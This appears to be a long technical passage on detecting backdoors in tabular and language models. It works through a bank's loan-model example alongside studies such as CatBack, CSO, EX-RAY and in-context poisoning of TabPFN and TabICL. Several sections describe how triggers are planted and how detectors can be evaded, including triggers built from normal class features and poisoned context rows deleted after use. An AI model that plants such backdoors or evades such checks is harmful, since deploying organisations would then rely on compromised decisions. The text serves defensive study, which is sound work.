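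In the partial-dependence plot for a backdoored neural network, the average score dropped sharply at certain low standard deviations of TTL. Bachl and colleagues argue that this column should have almost no influence, so the drop is a reason to suspect a backdoor. The trigger also altered the minimum, maximum and mean TTL, but the plot for a single column was enough to expose it.

A sweep can easily miss such a notch if the values it tries are too far apart. If one packet in ten has a TTL that differs by 1 from the rest, the standard deviation of the TTL is 0.3, and a sweep that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on skips that value. Bachl and colleagues plotted the range from 0 to 5 separately.

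The plots for the mean TTL were just as strange, though not because of a backdoor. Both the neural network and a random forest clearly depended on this column because attacks and normal traffic happened to have different TTL values in the data. Bachl and colleagues consider such a pattern undesirable whatever its origin, since an intruder could exploit it to disguise an attack. That argument is strong for intrusion detection, where intruders can set the TTL of their own packets, but weaker for income, which a bank can verify.

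They also advise against giving a model every available column. Their backdoor was possible only because the table included several columns based on the TTL. A bank could similarly disable a trigger hidden in the last digits of the requested amount by rounding the amount before passing it to the model.

Partial-dependence plots have the same problem with impossible rows as the sub-grade sweep. Bachl and colleagues therefore also used accumulated local effects, which consider only rows whose real value is close to w. The method averages the slope of the model's output over those rows,

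d/dw ALEᵢ(w) = E[∂f/∂Xᵢ | Xᵢ = w],

and adds up the slopes along the column. For sub-grade, the average at each value would include only loans that really have about that sub-grade, so their grade and interest rate would match.

But this also makes the method less suited to finding out-of-range triggers. Bachl and colleagues averaged over the 10 rows closest to each value. For an elevation of 4,057, the 10 closest clean rows would all come from the top of the real range, and their slopes would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour 200 metres higher.

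A more recent method doesn't require guessing values, but it needs data that contain the trigger. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, calculated how much each of 121 columns contributed to each prediction of a backdoored intrusion detector, then grouped rows with similar contributions. This works because a network with piecewise linear neurons behaves like a weighted sum near any one row. The bank has no poisoned training data, so it could use this method only on incoming applications, after some of them had contained the trigger.

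When the trigger used one column, the maximum TTL, all but 3 of 3,236 triggered rows ended up in a separate group. When it used two columns, 430 of 3,573 triggered rows stayed among the ordinary rows. Høyheim and colleagues suspect that their method is less robust against triggers that use several columns, though they tested it on only one synthetic data set. They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from correlations between columns. An analyst has to recognise that a detector shouldn't classify traffic by its TTL alone.

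## Running the optimiser on mixed columns

A sweep can't cover every combination of three columns at a fine resolution. An optimiser follows the model's gradients instead, so the bank could run the mask-and-pattern search of Neural Cleanse on its loan model. But Wang and colleagues designed that search for images, where every number is a pixel value on the same scale. To use it on a table, the bank has to decide how to scale the columns, how to represent categories, which columns a trigger may use and how to measure a trigger's size. Each decision can change which trigger the search returns.

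### Scaling can change which trigger is smallest

The blending formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ works on any numerical column, but only if the pattern Δ has limits. Pixel brightness has a fixed maximum, but income doesn't. Suppose an applicant earns 20,000 and needs 30,000. A mask value of 0.01 is enough if the pattern value is 1,020,000, because 0.99 × 20,000 + 0.01 × 1,020,000 = 30,000. With a pattern value of 10,020,000, a mask value of 0.001 has the same effect. The search could therefore shrink the mask almost to nothing, and the mask's size would mean very little. To prevent this, the bank has to cap the pattern value for each column, for example at the highest value in its records.

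The choice of cap or scale affects how triggers compare. Suppose two changes each get every refused applicant approved. The natural one adds 40,000 to income, which has a standard deviation of 40,000 and ranges from 0 to 1,200,000. The planted one adds 2 to the number of years in the current job, which has a standard deviation of 5 and ranges from 0 to 40.

| Unit of measurement | Natural change (income) | Planted change (years) | Smaller change |
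|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 40,000 | 2 | planted |
| Standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.4 | planted |
| Share of the column's range | 0.033 | 0.05 | natural |

Scaling a table's columns by standard deviation and scaling them by range are both common, but they lead to opposite results here. A few very high earners are enough to cause this, because they widen the range of income so much that a rise of 40,000 is only a small share of it.

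A mask-and-pattern search that caps each column at its highest value behaves much like scaling by range. Adding 40,000 to an income of 60,000 takes a mask value of about 0.035, while adding 2 years to 5 takes about 0.057. If the bank capped income at 200,000 instead, the income change would need a mask value of 0.29, and the planted trigger would again be the smaller change. But the search would then miss any trigger that relies on an income above that cap.

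### Keeping categories valid

One-hot columns can't take intermediate values. Suppose a renter is encoded as (1, 0, 0), an owner as (0, 1, 0) and a mortgage holder as (0, 0, 1). Blending a renter with the owner pattern at a mask value of 0.4 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), which isn't a valid category. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for testing models against adversarial examples that repairs such values by setting the highest value in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0.

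That repair would turn (0.6, 0.4, 0) back into an ordinary renter. A trigger that worked on the blended row might have no effect on the repaired one, so the bank should measure the success rate on repaired rows.

Mask size is also a problem if each one-hot column has its own mask value, because turning every applicant into a valid home owner then means overwriting all three columns. For a feature with 50 categories, such as the US state, the mask norm would be 50, compared with 1 for overwriting income. The search would almost never choose the state, even if the attacker had used it in the trigger. Giving each group of one-hot columns a single mask value and letting the pattern select the category removes this penalty.

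Ordinary distances have a milder version of the same bias. According to *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025), switching a one-hot category always adds a large, fixed distance, while a numerical change that fools the model equally well can be much smaller. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) tested four standard methods for creating adversarial examples on three mixed data sets and found that they changed numerical features almost exclusively. *TabAttackBench* (2025) reports the same preference for most methods, but not for projected gradient descent, which was one of those four. A trigger search also relies on gradients, so it may well overlook categorical triggers.

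Numbering the categories avoids one-hot groups but puts the categories in an order. If rent is 0, own is 1 and mortgage is 2, a change from rent to mortgage counts as twice as large as a change from rent to own. An order makes sense for credit grades but not for housing. The model's accuracy doesn't help the bank choose a coding. In *CatBack*'s tests on census data, one-hot coding, numbering and a coding based on how common each category is gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other for every type of model.

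### Which columns to search, and what counts as small

The bank can exclude a column by fixing its mask value at 0. If it verifies income and credit grade, it can exclude both and leave the requested amount in the search. The search then can't return the natural trigger in income, which might otherwise hide a planted one. However, the bank risks excluding a column that applicants can manipulate.

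Excluding a column rules out every change to it, but some changes are difficult rather than impossible. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) notes that an attacker can change some categories more freely than others, depending on what they represent. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) gives each feature its own cost function and adds up the costs. A bank could use such costs in place of the mask norm, though it would have to estimate them.

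Some combinations of values are impossible even when each value is valid on its own. For example, a web page can't have 100% empty links and 20% external links. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses database methods to learn rules from the data that exclude such combinations, then adjusts its adversarial examples to obey them. In the loan data, similar rules could exclude the contradictions between grade and sub-grade that complicated the column sweep.

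Ben-Tov and colleagues also penalise both the number of changed features and the largest change, measured in standardised units. Limiting only the number would allow changes of any size, and limiting only the size would allow small changes to many features. Using both is a sensible compromise, but it is not a standard, and *CatBack* says that researchers have no accepted measure of how noticeable a trigger is in a table.

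### Neural Cleanse against CatBack

Tajalli, Koffas and Picek presented *CatBack* at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026. Their attack plants a trigger that shifts numerical and categorical columns together. Each column shifts by the same amount in every row and stays within its limits.

The table below gives the Neural Cleanse anomaly index for FT-Transformer, SAINT and TabNet models on five data sets. For the backdoored models, the poisoning rate was 2%, the target class was 1, and the trigger worked on 88 to 100% of rows. Each cell lists the backdoored model's index first, then the clean model's.

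| Data set | Classes | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6744 | 0.3699 / 0.6735 | 0.6694 / 0.6731 |
| Bank Marketing | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6745 | 0.6716 / 0.6730 | 0.6735 / 0.6744 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6744 | 0.6744 / 0.6744 | 0.6644 / 0.6856 |
| Higgs Boson | 2 | 0.6745 / 0.6844 | 0.6699 / 0.6838 | 0.6740 / 0.6846 |
| Forest Cover Type | 7 | 0.0033 / 0.0091 | 1.5170 / 0.6742 | 0.0046 / 1.9131 |

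Every index is below the threshold of 2, which *CatBack* calls "a complete failure of the method". For the four two-class data sets, however, the failure is unrelated to the attack, because the index of a two-class model is always 0.6745. As expected, 23 of the 24 two-class values lie between 0.66 and 0.69.

*CatBack* explains the 0.67 differently. It describes the number as the standard deviation of a Laplace distribution and takes it to mean that the recovered masks were within the usual range around the median. The number comes from the normal distribution, and with two classes it appears whatever the masks are, so it doesn't show that they were within that range.

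The same problem affects *CatBack*'s test of another defence, Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations in a network's internal activity. Beatrix also standardises its result with the median absolute deviation, then takes the logarithm. In 11 of the 12 two-class models, the result was −0.3938 or −0.3939, and the logarithm of 0.6745 is −0.3938. These results therefore give no more information about the attack than those from Neural Cleanse.

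The value of 0.3699 for SAINT on the census data is harder to explain, because the plain formula can't produce it. One possibility is that the code adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If h is half the gap between the two mask norms and e is the constant, the index becomes

h / (1.4826·h + e),

which equals 0.3699 when h is about 0.82 times e. The two masks would then have been almost identical. A misprint for 0.6699 is also possible. Neither explanation accounts for the four clean models with values between 0.6838 and 0.6856, which are too high for the formula, with or without the constant. The adaptation to tables must have changed something in the calculation, but *CatBack* doesn't explain what.

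### What the forest models show

Only the forest data, with seven classes, can test the anomaly index. Interpreting the results requires knowing which class each score belongs to, which *CatBack* doesn't state directly. However, scores of 0.0033, 0.0046 and 0.0091 can't belong to the class with the smallest mask. At least half of a model's mask norms lie between the smallest norm and the median, so the MAD can't exceed the smallest norm's distance from the median, and the class with the smallest mask always has an index of at least 0.6745. These scores must belong to classes whose mask norms are close to the median.

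The most likely reading is that every score belongs to the target class, since *CatBack* describes the purpose of the test as measuring "how detectable the target class is". On that reading, the three types of model behaved differently:

- In FT-Transformer, the target class was almost exactly at the median with and without the backdoor.
- In SAINT, the backdoor moved the target class further from the median, from 0.67 to 1.52, but not far enough for an alarm.
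- In TabNet, the target class was nearly far enough from the median for an alarm in the clean model, at 1.91, and almost exactly at the median in the backdoored one.

The index does not show whether a mask is larger or smaller than the median, so even the increase for SAINT might not be a sign of the backdoor. Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class in any of the three backdoored models. The published scores cover only one class per model, so it might have flagged a different class in some of them.

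The evidence also doesn't show why the search failed. Elevation or another sensitive feature may have made every class easy to reach, as in the invented example with seven small masks. The form of the trigger may also have mattered, because the attack adds the same amounts to every row, whereas the blending formula pulls every row towards the same values. The target class contains 49% of all forest rows, so it might have been easy to reach even without a backdoor. The categorical columns may have contributed too. They make up 44 of the 54 columns, and the models received them as integers. Networks like FT-Transformer usually look up a separate learned vector for each category, and no such vector exists for category 0.4, so the search would have needed some way to handle fractional values.

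The mask norms of all seven classes and the success rates of the recovered triggers would help separate these explanations. With only one backdoored and one clean score for each type of model, the experiment shows only that this adaptation of Neural Cleanse missed three backdoors in forest models, not that trigger inversion fails on tables in general.

### Models that read labelled rows as context

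Some newer models for tables would need a different search. Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL learn in advance from many tables, most of them artificial. To make a prediction, a user gives the model some labelled rows, called the context, along with the row to classify. The model uses the context much as a conventional model uses training data, but its weights don't change.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, planted backdoors in the context rows given to TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. They used two network traffic data sets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, which have only numerical features. Each run had 2,000 context rows, half attacks and half benign traffic, and 1,000 test rows. They put a trigger into some context rows and labelled those rows benign. They added the same trigger to malicious test rows and counted how many the model classified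 as benign.

With only 10 poisoned rows in the context, the average attack success rate over five runs was:

| Data set | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| N-BaIoT | 100% | 99.7% |

On CIC-IDS2017, both models reached 100% with 40 poisoned rows, and their clean accuracy stayed above 99.8% even with 400. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context had much less influence. Filling up to 20% of the context with rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy.

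XGBoost served as a control, and its attack success rate was 0% throughout. The trigger was therefore not a natural trigger for XGBoost, though it might have been one for the other two models. The 0% rate isn't evidence that XGBoost resists backdoors, because the researchers trained it only on clean rows.

Natural triggers were probably rarer in this experiment than in the original tables, because Nassiri and colleagues had removed every feature that could classify more than 97% of rows correctly by itself (seven in CIC-IDS2017 and one in N-BaIoT). This made the prediction task less trivial, but those features were also the most likely to cause false alarms in a trigger search.

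A search for such a backdoor has to examine the weights and the context together. If the bank downloaded the same weights and ran the search with its own clean context, it would find nothing, because the backdoor is in the poisoned rows. It would have to keep the exact context the deployed model used, hold it fixed, and search for changes to the row being classified that activate the backdoor. The bank has to repeat the search whenever the context changes, because the same weights may then give different answers.

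If the bank has access to the context, it can also inspect the rows that carry the backdoor, which it could not do with the outsourced loan model. One version of the trigger put the chosen features ten standard deviations above their mean, which a simple range check would catch. The bank could then remove suspicious rows and repeat the search without retraining. Djilani (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, made such models more robust by gradually replacing context rows without changing the weights, but that work concerned adversarial examples rather than backdoors.

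Even with the right context, a trigger search can't find every kind of poisoning. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) replaced context rows with copies of one target row that had the wrong label. Over 30 data sets, one copy reversed 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's, and three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Performance on other rows hardly changed. The attack affects only the copied row, so there is no shared trigger to reconstruct.

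If the model reads its context from a live database, the attacker can also delete the copy after the prediction, so a later search would not find it. Alparslan therefore recommends logging the context of every prediction and checking it for duplicates of the row being classified. In the experiment, this check found every poisoned row and raised an alarm for about 2% of test rows when there was no attack. It would miss a poisoned row that was similar to the target but not identical.

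## Telling a natural trigger from a planted one

Suppose the bank's search returns a small change that gets nearly every refused applicant approved. That change may be the company's secret trigger, or it may only reflect how heavily the model relies on income. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that nobody can tell the two apart without some assumption about planted triggers. The bank can choose among four checks, each based on a different assumption.

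| Check | A trigger counts as natural if | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap | it changes the internal features that normally separate the two classes | a few clean rows per class and access to the neurons |
| Class subspace orthogonalisation | it loses its effect once the search avoids the target class's normal features | a few clean rows per class and access to the neurons |
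| Calibrated inversion | it still works after a repair of the model | enough clean rows for a repair |
| Reference models | it also works on models known to be clean | enough clean rows to train such models |

Of the studies discussed here, only one, on reference models, included tables. What the other three checks would do on tables is therefore inference.

### Comparing the trigger with the difference between the classes

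EX-RAY runs after a trigger search such as ABS to filter out false alarms. Liu and colleagues designed it on the assumption that a natural trigger works by resembling the features that distinguish the target class, while a planted one uses something else. Under this assumption, a patch that makes the model classify hummingbirds as juncos is natural if it looks like a junco's head, but planted if it is a purple polygon.

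The method splits the network into a part g, which turns an input into internal activations, and a part h, which turns activations into a class. Let x_V be an input from the class the trigger is meant to change (the victim class, V) and x_T an input from the target class, T. EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M over the neurons such that exchanging the marked activations also exchanges the answers:

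h(M·g(x_V) + (1 − M)·g(x_T)) = V

h((1 − M)·g(x_V) + M·g(x_T)) = T.

As in Neural Cleanse, mask values between 0 and 1 mix the two. The check then has five steps:

1. Find the mask M₁ that exchanges the answers for clean inputs of V and T.
2. Add the recovered trigger to the inputs of V, and find the mask M₂ that exchanges the answers for inputs with and without it.
3. Classify the trigger as natural if the masks overlap enough:

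   Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

   where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.
4. If they don't, use each mask in place of the other. The trigger still counts as natural if more than 80% of the answers change as intended.
5. Report a backdoor if at least one recovered trigger is not natural.

For example, let M₁ be (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and M₂ be (0.8, 0, 0.4, 0). The smaller values at each position add up to 0.8, and M₂, the mask with the smaller sum, adds up to 1.2. The overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%, so the trigger is natural if β is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7.

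Both equations are necessary because a trigger can also work by hiding features of the victim class. When Liu and colleagues used only the second equation on one clean model, they got two masks that shared a single entry, although the trigger was natural. With both equations, the masks overlapped substantially.

### What EX-RAY gains and loses

At its largest size limit, ABS had raised over 400 false alarms in the second round of TrojAI. For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues chose smaller limits, such as 900 pixels in that round, but ABS still flagged many clean models:

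| Models | Backdoors caught by ABS | Caught with EX-RAY | False alarms from ABS | False alarms with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, patches | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| Round 3, patches | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, patches | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
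| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms and lost 0 to 30% of the correct detections. In round 2, it raised the number of missed patch backdoors from 22 to 78, although Liu and colleagues call the loss of correct detections small.

Whether that is a good trade depends again on how common backdoors are. If 10 models in 1,000 have one, as in the earlier example, ABS alone would catch about 9 and raise about 390 false alarms at the round 2 rates for patches, so 2% of its alarms would be real. With EX-RAY, it would catch about 7 and raise 34 false alarms, so 17% would be real. A bank that can investigate 40 models but not 400 would be better off with EX-RAY, though one with a single model and plenty of time might prefer to investigate the original alarm.

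EX-RAY's results also depend on the trigger search that precedes it. When run after Neural Cleanse in round 2, it cut false alarms from 332 to 73 but also cut correct detections from 180 to 127. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 73%, but labeling every model clean would have been 67% accurate.

The filter also makes it practical to search for large triggers, which normally produces too many false alarms. In one test, the trigger was a combination of two ordinary objects, and ABS was allowed to alter 600 of an image's 1,024 pixels. ABS flagged all 25 models, though only 5 had a backdoor. EX-RAY kept the 5 correct alarms and cleared 16 of the 20 clean models. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports 80 to 88% accuracy on such complex attacks, against 50 to 70% for three existing scanners.

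Some false alarms remain because the two classes are nearly identical. Almost any small change to the input can then flip the model's prediction, even a change that resembles neither class, so the masks don't overlap.

An attacker can also train the model so that triggered inputs produce the same activations as real members of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this on one model and compared it with 20 clean ones. They could still detect the backdoor, but under the strongest workable version of the attack, the detector also falsely flagged 65% of the clean models. The attack did not change the clean models, so false alarms presumably rose because catching the backdoored model required a looser threshold. This version of the attack also lowered the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs to 82%, from 89% under the weakest version.

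### A planted trigger in the most important column

EX-RAY's assumption fails if the attacker builds the trigger from a feature that separates the classes. This happened in one TrojAI model whose victim and target classes differed in the colour of the sign's border, red or white. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and EX-RAY classified it as natural.

In a table, the obvious equivalent is a trigger in the most important column. In an invented example, a loan model depends only on the credit grade, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and a single neuron encodes the grade. The model approves grades 1 to 3. The company has also trained it to approve a grade of 8, the out-of-range value from the Lending Club experiments.

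| Pair of rows | Grade neuron | Effect of exchanging it | Resulting mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant and approved applicant | 6 and 2 | answers change places | 1 for grade, 0 elsewhere |
| Refused applicant without and with the trigger | 6 and 8 | answers change places | 1 for grade, 0 elsewhere |

The masks are identical, so the overlap is 100% and EX-RAY classifies the planted trigger as natural for any β below 1. Step 4 can't correct the mistake, because exchanging two identical masks changes nothing.

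The masks record which neurons matter but not what values they take. Real approved applicants have a grade of 1 to 3 and the triggered ones have an 8, so anyone who looked at the values would notice the difference. Liu and colleagues tested a check that compares values by measuring the distance between the activations of triggered inputs and those of real target-class inputs. On the round 2 patches, it caught 188 backdoors and raised 93 false alarms, which was worse than EX-RAY. But the two checks make mistakes for different reasons, so a bank could run both and investigate any trigger that either one flags.

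The outcome also depends on how the network stores the backdoor. If a separate neuron responded to the grade of 8, M₂ would mark that neuron instead of the grade neuron, so the masks would not overlap and EX-RAY would report the trigger.

EX-RAY should correctly find no backdoor in the clean income model. Income separates approved from refused applicants, and the recovered trigger changes income, so both masks mark the same neurons. Expected transferability would wrongly report a backdoor in this model. EX-RAY also works with only two classes, because it examines each pair of classes without comparing it to others. It can't examine XGBoost models, because they have no neurons.

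### Keeping the search away from normal features

EX-RAY classifies only the triggers it is given. In the earlier invented model with a strong income effect, the search returned a change in income and did not find the planted trigger in three other columns. EX-RAY would correctly classify the income change as natural, and the bank would then wrongly accept the model.

Class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the trigger search so that it can't use a class's normal features. The search can normally reach the backdoor's target class through either those features or the backdoor, but it can reach any other class only through normal features. Without them, only the target class should remain easy to reach.

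The idea is exact for a simple linear model in which each class has a list of weights, w, and an input y gets the score w·y. Among inputs of length 1, the highest score is the length of w. Suppose a class without a backdoor has the weights (5, 0, 0) and the target class has (3, 0, 2), where the 2 comes from the backdoor. The highest scores are 5 and about 3.6, so the class without a backdoor looks more suspicious. Now suppose that clean inputs of both classes vary only in the first two features. If we allow only inputs at right angles to those two features, the highest scores become 0 and 2, and only the target class looks suspicious.

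This exact version would not work on most tables. The loan data, for example, has 68 columns, so 68 approved applicants with linearly independent rows would span the whole space and leave no direction to search.

For neural networks, Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict ban. They first learn a mask v for each class that marks the activations the model needs to recognise it. BTI-DBF learns a similar mask, but only one for the whole model. They then penalise a candidate input z for class t by

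C(z) = average of max(0, cos(a(z), v ⊙ a(x))) over clean inputs x of class t,

where a gives the internal activations. The cosine is 1 if two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The search minimises its usual objective plus λ·C(z).

A calculation shows how this could help in the loan model. The income change has size 1.5 and the planted trigger has size 3. Suppose their similarities to normal approved applicants are 0.9 and 0.1. The search then prefers the planted trigger if

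3 + 0.1·λ < 1.5 + 0.9·λ,

which is true for any λ above 1.875. With a smaller λ, the search still returns the income change.

Yang and colleagues added the penalty to several detectors and tested each on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per setting, running it five times on every model. The table gives the share of runs on clean models that ended in a false alarm, without and then with the penalty. PT-RED searches for small changes in pixel values, while MMBD searches for an input that puts one class as far ahead of the others as possible.

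| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% → 30% | 38% → 26% | 90% → 72% |
| PT-RED | 38% → 28% | 58% → 34% | 0% → 0% |
| MMBD | 14% → 4% | 24% → 14% | 22% → 12% |

The penalty consistently helped MMBD, but Neural Cleanse still raised far too many false alarms with it. The gains in detection were often larger. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse's detection rate rose from 26% to 54% for warping triggers and from 44% to 74% for triggers that differ from image to image. These detection rates are lower than in most studies because Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rates at which the attacks still worked.

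### Natural triggers made of words

The problem is easiest to see in text. A film review that contains "masterpiece" is probably positive, so adding that word to negative reviews makes an honest model change its answer. *CSO-LLM* applies the penalty to language models that classify text. Its version compares two changes inside the model: the change that a candidate phrase z causes in a review x from another class, and the change that would turn x into a real review x′ of the target class. If φ gives the model's internal state, the penalty is the average of

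cos(φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)).

The search ranks candidates from lowest to highest by M + λ·C, where C is this penalty and M is lower when z pushes the model more strongly towards the target class. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the candidate "Effective" had M = 0.241 and C = 0.327, and "seriously" had M = 0.798 and C = 0.100. Without the penalty, "Effective" came first and "seriously" came 830th. With λ = 50, "seriously" scored 5.8 and rose to second place, while "Effective" scored 16.6 and fell to 2,354th.

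The penalty had just as large an effect on detection. On a task with seven topics, the word-by-word search with the penalty detected 9 or 10 of every 10 backdoored Qwen3-4B models and flagged one of 10 clean models. Without the penalty, the search flagged all 10 clean models and never identified the right target class for the trigger "Tell me seriously". Across 10 models with that three-word trigger, the search recovered 25 to 30 of the 30 trigger words with the penalty and 5 to 8 without it.

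The word-by-word search takes about 23 hours for a small model. A version that searches the numerical representations of words takes 20 minutes and detects nearly as many backdoors, but it doesn't recover the trigger's words.

Some of the same researchers later used the penalty in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) to search for a backdoor that makes summaries several times longer than the user requested. Words such as "Expanded" and "Detailed" are natural triggers here, since any model writes more when asked to. The penalty reduced the share of clean models that the search flagged from 70–100% to 0–30%, and the search still caught at least 80% of backdoored models.

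An attacker who knows about the penalty can build the trigger from the target class's normal features. The two tests of this attack gave different results. Yang and colleagues used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the target class "dog", and MMBD with the penalty still detected the backdoor in at least 90% of runs. *CSO-LLM* used positive words as triggers, with positive reviews as the target class. It detected "magnificent" in 8 to 10 of 10 models but "fabulous magnificent" in none.

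The second trigger was less secret, though. Other positive words, such as "excellent", also activated the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the models with the neutral trigger. A filter that removes out-of-place words from reviews also stopped it.

A loan model should behave similarly. The penalty would discourage the search from raising income or improving the credit grade, because both make a refused applicant look like an approved one. A trigger in the last digits of the requested amount would not make the applicant look approved, so it should rise in the ranking. A trigger that relies on an excellent grade could stay hidden, like "fabulous magnificent". The bank might then notice that other good grades work almost as well, but a model without a backdoor would show the same pattern.

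### Testing the trigger before and after a repair

Another test is to repair the model and see whether the trigger still works. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) assumes that repairing a model with clean data removes planted behaviour but leaves natural weaknesses mostly intact, because the repaired model is still very similar to the original. Lukas and Kerschbaum developed their method, calibrated trigger inversion, after Neural Cleanse kept finding natural triggers, including one that looked like an aeroplane and made the model predict "airplane".

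The method goes as follows:

1. Make a copy of the model and repair it with a small set of clean, labelled images.
2. For each class c, search for a trigger that makes the original model answer c while the repaired model still gives the correct answer.
3. Compare how often the trigger leads to c in the two models, using images that played no part in the search.
4. Take the largest difference over all classes as the model's score.

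With f for the original model and f* for the repaired one, the difference in step 3 is

P[f(x + T) = c] − P[f*(x + T) = c].

If a trigger works on 99% of inputs before the repair and 3% after it, the score is 0.96. If it works on 99% before and 97% after, the score is 0.02, and the trigger is probably natural. The algorithm printed in the paper instead subtracts the share of triggered images that the repaired model classifies correctly. This is probably a misprint, because it would give a perfectly repaired backdoor a score near zero.

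Lukas and Kerschbaum report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.65 and 0.76 for six attacks, which is too low to determine whether a single model is backdoored. On ImageNet, it was at least 0.95 for four of the attacks, but 0.55 and 0.63 for the other two. The ImageNet figures are less certain because they trained only three models per setting.

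The results also depended on how many images the attacker had poisoned. With 5 poisoned images out of 50,000, a patch trigger worked 69% of the time and the AUC was 0.56. With 20, the trigger worked 99% of the time and the AUC was 0.80. The method beat Neural Cleanse at every poisoning rate tested.

Liu and colleagues provide some separate evidence for the assumption. They repaired five clean and five backdoored models by training them to ignore the recovered triggers, then searched for triggers again. The average size of the smallest natural trigger rose from 25.8 to 60.2, and the average size of the smallest planted trigger rose from 19 to 97. Planted triggers were easier to remove, but the repair also weakened natural triggers, so the two differ in degree.

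Lukas and Kerschbaum built a backdoor that uses only a small, random part of the model's weights. After their repair, it still worked at least 75% of the time, and the AUC for detecting it was at most 0.66. This check would misclassify a planted trigger that survives the repair as natural. The attack requires control of the training, so this is the most worrying result for the bank, because the company that trains its model could use it.

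On tabular data, the method should find no backdoor in the clean income model, because repairing it with real loans would preserve the effect of income. The in-range Higgs trigger is harder to identify as planted because it worked almost as well on clean models as on poisoned ones. Even a perfect repair would lower its success rate by only about 10 percentage points, for a score of about 0.1. The trigger with a grade of 8 is also harder to identify. No real loan has that grade, so retraining on real loans would not directly change the model's output for that value.

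### Comparison with clean models

The simplest check is to apply the recovered trigger to models the bank knows are clean. If it works on them too, the trigger is natural. For the grade of 8, a clean decision-tree model would treat 8 like 7, because no training row would cause it to separate the two. It would refuse the applicant, whereas the suspect model approves. The check therefore catches the planted trigger that the overlap test classified as natural, provided the check uses the trigger's actual values.

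The bank needs more than one clean model for comparison, because clean models differ in their natural triggers. Suppose one clean model in five has a particular natural trigger. If the bank trains ten independent reference models, there is an 11% chance that none of them has it, and the bank would then wrongly conclude that somebody planted it. With 20 reference models, the chance falls to 1%.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) automated the comparison in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. They trained many small models for the same task, some clean and some with a wide variety of planted triggers. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs on ten specially chosen inputs. To test a suspect model, they ran it on the same ten inputs and gave its outputs to the classifier.

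This method needs only the suspect model's output probabilities, so it works even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. Its average AUC was 0.97 over tasks with images, speech, text and tables, but that average doesn't show how well it did on tables alone. Against an attacker who knew the system, a version with some randomly chosen parts reached an AUC of about 0.90. The method doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so it can't show whether a particular change is natural, but the bank can use the clean models trained along the way to find out.

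Xu and colleagues also tried training the classifier on clean models only, so that they would not have to guess what an attacker might do. This worked well in some cases and poorly in others.

A reference model can be useful even if it is much less accurate than the model under test. This weakens an objection that *CSO-LLM* raises to all reference models, that a buyer who has a clean model for the task could just use that one. Xu and colleagues needed clean data equal to only 2% of the suspect model's training set. For a model trained on 100,000 loans, that is 2,000 loans, which is too few for a good credit model but may be enough to show what happens when every applicant gets a certain grade.

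The bank in the example still has the records it sent to the company, so it can train reference models on all of them. This mainly requires computing time and expertise, and small models for tables need little computing time. A buyer of a ready-made model is worse off if the supplier trained it on loans from other lenders. The buyer's loans may lack a pattern that was real in the supplier's data. The reference models would not learn that pattern, so a natural trigger based on it would look planted.

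A buyer without enough data can use copies of the suspect model instead. *CSO-LLM* does this to choose its settings. It retrains some copies briefly on clean examples and plants a known trigger in others. It then selects the settings that best detect the known trigger while raising few alarms on the copies without it. Li and colleagues, who use the same procedure with ten copies, estimate that it takes about 80% of the total computing time.

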